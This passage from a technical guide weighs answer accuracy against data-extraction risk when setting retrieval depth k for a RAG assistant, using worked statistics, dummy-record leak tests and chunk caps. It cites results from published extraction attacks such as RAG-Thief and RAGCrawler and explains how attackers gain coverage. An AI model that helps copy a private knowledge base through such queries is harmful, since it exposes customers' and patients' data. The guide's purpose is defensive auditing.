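Comparing two values of k is easier if both runs use the same questions. Most questions get the same result at both settings, so only the ones that change matter. Let *G* be the number that the assistant answers correctly only at the larger k, and *L* the number that it answers correctly only at the smaller one. Then:

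$$\text{difference} = \frac{G - L}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{G + L}}{n}$$

Suppose the owner tests the same 500 questions at k = 5 and k = 10, and accuracy rises from 76.0% (380 correct) to 79.6% (398 correct). If 38 answers changed from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the difference is 3.6 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the true gain is probably between 0.6 and 6.6 points. With a separate set of 500 questions for each k, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and the range would run from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 8.7.

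To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.6 points, the owner needs about 700 questions if each one runs at both settings and answers change as often as in this example. With a separate set of questions for each setting, the owner would need about 2,100 per set. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 4,700 shared questions, assuming that 6% of the answers change. Few owners will label that many, so they should treat gaps of a point or less as ties.

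Some answers also change between identical runs because the generator's wording is partly random. Running the whole test twice at k = 10 shows how many. If 25 answers change between those two runs, 25 changes between k = 10 and k = 20 are no evidence that k had an effect. The test should also hide each answer's k from the people or models grading it.

When two values of k give equally good answers, there is good reason to choose the smaller one. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested k = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between 41% and 46% of answers exactly matched the correct one, with the highest share at k = 5 and k = 10. The paper adopted k = 5, which earlier work had also used.

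### Testing a copy with dummy records

An extraction test on the live system would mix attack queries with customers' questions and could expose real data to the testers. The owner should run it on a copy with the same number of chunks, because the chunks retrieved by different queries overlap differently in a smaller collection. The test also needs written authorisation that names the accounts, the dates and the people who may see the results. If another company hosts the generator, its terms may restrict such tests.

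Before the test, the owner adds perhaps 200 dummy tickets. Each one reads like a real ticket but describes an invented fault, with an error code that exists nowhere else and a made-up fix. If the code or the fix appears in an answer, the ticket has leaked, even if the rest of the wording is different. If 30 of the 200 leak, the estimated leak rate is 15%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

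The dummy tickets should match the real ones in subject and length. An odd string of characters can change a ticket's vector, so the owner should check that the retriever returns dummy and real tickets about equally often. If it doesn't, the dummy tickets will give a misleading estimate for the real ones.

The test needs at least one attack that uses requests for the generator to copy text and one that uses only ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues released LeakDojo partly so that owners could audit deployed systems, and Qi and colleagues also released the code for their 2026 benchmark. The attacks use a modest number of tokens. When Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens for three attacks on four collections, each run used fewer than 430,000 input tokens and 720,000 output tokens.

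The owner can also use the test to check monitoring, by recording whether the attack raised an alert and after how many queries. In 2023 guidelines, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and partner agencies recommend controls on the query interface to detect and prevent attempts to extract confidential information. OWASP advises keeping detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. If these logs include the account, the time and the final list of chunks for each query, the owner can also use them to draw the plot and set a cap on distinct chunks.

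### A company with 20,000 chunks

Suppose the support assistant's knowledge base has grown to 20,000 chunks of about 400 tokens each, and every account can send 200 queries a day. All the figures in this case are invented. At each of three values of k, the owner has tested 500 questions and run the strongest available attack for one day's worth of queries.

| | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
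| Accuracy | 76.0% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Most chunks one account can retrieve in a day | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Distinct chunks retrieved in the test attack | 430 | 780 | 1,350 |
| Days until the ceiling reaches 20,000 chunks | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Days to retrieve half by random draws | 14 | 7 | 4 |

Plotted against distinct chunks, accuracy rises from k = 5 to k = 10 and then stays flat. The first increase in k raises accuracy by 3.6 points and adds 350 chunks to the test attack's total, while the second adds another 570 chunks without improving accuracy.

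k = 20 is hard to justify here. It exposes more of the collection than k = 10, doubles the cost of retrieved text and answers one fewer question correctly. A one-question difference is not evidence that k = 20 is worse. But if 14 questions improved and 15 got worse, the standard error of the difference would be 1.1 points, so any true advantage of k = 20 would probably be below two points. An owner would need a separate reason to choose it, such as a group of important questions that need evidence from many tickets.

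The choice between 5 and 10 depends on the tolerance, which the owner should state before seeing the results:

$$k^{*} = \text{the smallest } k \text{ with } \text{accuracy}(k) \ge \text{best accuracy} - \text{tolerance}$$

With a tolerance of 2 points, the choice is k = 10. With a tolerance of 4 points, it is k = 5, although the true loss at k = 5 could be as high as 6.6 points. If 2,000 questions gave the same pattern, the range for that loss would narrow to between 2.1 and 5.1 points.

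To set the tolerance, the owner can estimate what 3.6 points are worth. If customers ask 10,000 questions a month, k = 10 gives about 360 more correct answers. If each wrong answer costs $8 of an engineer's time, that saves about $2,880 a month. Given the uncertainty in the test, the saving could be from $480 to $5,280. The extra text comes to 20 million tokens a month, which costs $20 at $1 per million.

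If a copied collection would cost the company $500,000, choosing k = 5 pays only if it lowers the monthly chance of a successful theft by at least about 0.6 percentage points. That depends on whether anyone reviews the logs during the extra time the attacker needs. With weekly reviews, an attacker could have retrieved at most 35% of the collection by the first review at k = 5, and at most 70% at k = 10. If nobody reviews the logs, the smaller k achieves little, because the attacker can continue for longer.

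### Why the daily limit is not enough

The limit of 200 queries resets every morning. After *d* days with *n* queries a day:

$$\text{coverage} \le \min\left(1, \frac{k \times n \times d}{D}\right)$$

At k = 5, the ceiling for a 30-day month is 30,000 chunks, which is more than the knowledge base contains. Lowering k or the daily limit delays when the ceiling reaches the size of the whole collection but doesn't prevent it. Ten accounts working together could reach that point in two days at k = 5 and one day at k = 10.

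Real attacks collect chunks more slowly than the ceiling allows. RAGCrawler needed between 4 and 22 times the minimum number of queries to reach half of a small collection at k = 10. If the same multiples applied here, one account would need roughly 20 to 110 days to reach half of the 20,000 chunks. An account that stays within its daily limit for that long may look like a busy customer.

A cap on distinct chunks sets a firmer limit. Suppose the owner finds in the logs that, at k = 10, 99% of honest accounts retrieve fewer than 600 different chunks in a quarter. A cap of 800 would hardly affect them. It would also limit one account to 4% of the collection at either k, so the owner should choose k = 10, which gives more accurate answers.

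If the cap resets every quarter, a person should review each account before renewing its allowance, because one account could otherwise reach 16% of the collection in a year. Copying the whole collection within one quarter would take at least 25 accounts.

### The same numbers for a public manual

If the 20,000 chunks come from a manual that anyone can download, copying them through the assistant does no harm, so the owner can skip the extraction test and choose k for accuracy and cost alone. Going from k = 5 to k = 10 adds 2,000 tokens to each question, or about 56,000 tokens for each additional correct answer, which is probably worthwhile. Going from 10 to 20 adds more tokens without improving the answers, so the owner again chooses k = 10.

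The owner should first check that everything in the index is public. A folder of manuals may also contain drafts, reviewers' comments or instructions meant only for service staff.

A query limit is still useful because automated traffic can run up a large bill. The 2026 OWASP list includes this risk as "unbounded consumption", in sixth place according to SC Media. The owner doesn't need a cap on distinct chunks.

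### The same numbers for medical records

Now suppose the 20,000 chunks are the records of 800 patients, with 25 chunks each. Without access rules, 160 queries (within the daily limit) at k = 5 could retrieve a chunk from every patient's record. Even at k = 1, one account could retrieve chunks from 200 patients' records in a day, so no value of k makes this acceptable.

OWASP describes a similar case, in which several groups of users share one database and a query from one group retrieves another group's data. If access rules let each doctor search only their own 40 patients' records, one account can retrieve at most 1,000 chunks, or 5% of the collection, whatever the value of k.

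The accuracy figures no longer apply once these rules are in place. The search now covers 1,000 chunks instead of 20,000, so fewer records of similar patients can rank above the right one. The owner has to measure accuracy again using accounts with realistic permissions.

A wrong answer about a patient's medication can do serious harm, so the tolerance should be small, which may well lead to a larger k than for the repair tickets. Reducing k to protect privacy would be a mistake here, because it would make answers less reliable when the access rules already provide most of the protection. The limits should count patients as well as chunks, since a doctor who reads 25 chunks is probably treating the patient if they all concern one person, but may be browsing if each concerns a different patient.

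If the hospital can't enforce such rules, it should leave the records out of the assistant.

### Defaults and ranges

If a system's owner doesn't set k, the software uses a default. Software that connects to a retrieval service can replace the service's default with its own. AWS's default is 5. A connector from LangChain, whose software links language models to other services, changes it to 4, while one from deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, keeps it at 5. AWS allows any number from 1 to 100, according to its technical reference.

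OpenAI's *Class* reference for its older Assistants interface gives a default that depends on the model.

| Software | Default | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 5 | 1 to 100 |
| LangChain's connector for AWS | 4 | not stated |
| deepset's connector for AWS | 5 | not stated |
| OpenAI, older Assistants interface | 20 for GPT-4 models, 5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 to 50 |

In that older interface, an owner who upgraded from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 without setting k would have quadrupled it. Setting k explicitly in the configuration prevents such unintended changes.

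The highest k allowed also matters, because at k = 100 the 200 daily queries in the worked case could retrieve all 20,000 chunks in one day. In deepset's connector, a k supplied with an individual query overrides the configured value. If an application takes this k from the customer's request, an attacker could raise it, so the server should enforce a maximum.

### When to repeat the tests

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organizations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly while in use. The joint guidelines from the British and American agencies suggest treating major updates like new versions, because changing the data, model or prompt can change how a system behaves. Neither document is specific to RAG. *Securing RAG* (2025) relates the risks and countermeasures for RAG systems to NIST's framework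 and OWASP's list, which may help an owner who has to address risks beyond leakage.

A new generator, embedding model, reranker or chunk length requires the full set of tests. Growth in the collection has a simpler effect. If the collection doubles from 20,000 chunks to 40,000, the same queries can retrieve only half as large a share of it, but more chunks compete for each place in the prompt.

The owner should use the same test questions, dummy records and attack settings in every round. If a hosted model can change without notice, rerunning a small part of the test every month will show whether it has changed.

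### Common errors and their signs

If an attempt to double k slows the search but leaves the logged prompts the same length, the owner has probably changed the candidate count instead. Accuracy and leakage will then appear not to depend on k, because the test never varied it.

**Leakage scores divided by k** can fall while exposure grows. In the worked case, the test attack retrieved 43% of its daily maximum at k = 5 and 34% at k = 20, but it reached three times as many chunks at k = 20 because the maximum rises with k. A leakage score reported without a count of distinct chunks may hide this growth.

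Testing with one weak attack makes a system look safer than it is. On the Enron emails, with DeepSeek-V3 as the generator, Pirates of the RAG had a leakage score of 6.8%, while RAG-Thief scored 64.4%. An attack's success can also depend on the retriever. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the target.

Published attacks also improve. When Qi and colleagues made each attack's queries more varied, all six attacks retrieved a larger share of distinct chunks, and IKEA's share rose from 24.5% to 35.5%. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could get, and the owner should leave a margin above it.

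Lowering k doesn't reduce the amount of text in each prompt if the chunks become proportionally longer. Suppose the owner merges the 20,000 chunks of 400 tokens into 10,000 chunks of 800 and lowers k from 10 to 5. Each prompt still contains 4,000 tokens, and the daily ceiling is still 10% of the collection.

If the chunking has to change, counting leaked chunks no longer gives a fair comparison. Qi and colleagues instead divided the number of key private facts an attack retrieved by the number of tokens retrieved. By this measure, attacks did worst against fixed-length chunks and much better against a database of short statements linking two things, such as a patient and a diagnosis, because these statements hold more private information per token.

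Ignoring repeated retrieval makes the ceiling too low. Repeated retrieval shows up in the log as more searches than questions. OpenAI's file search tool splits complex questions into several parallel searches, and deepset's connector tries agent-run retrieval first unless the owner turns it off. In the RAG Fusion deployment, two searches at k = 10 produced up to 20 results for one question. The ceiling stays the same if the software cuts the merged list back to 10 before building the prompt. Otherwise, 200 questions a day could bring in 4,000 chunks instead of 2,000, and the 20,000 chunks would be within reach after five days instead of ten.
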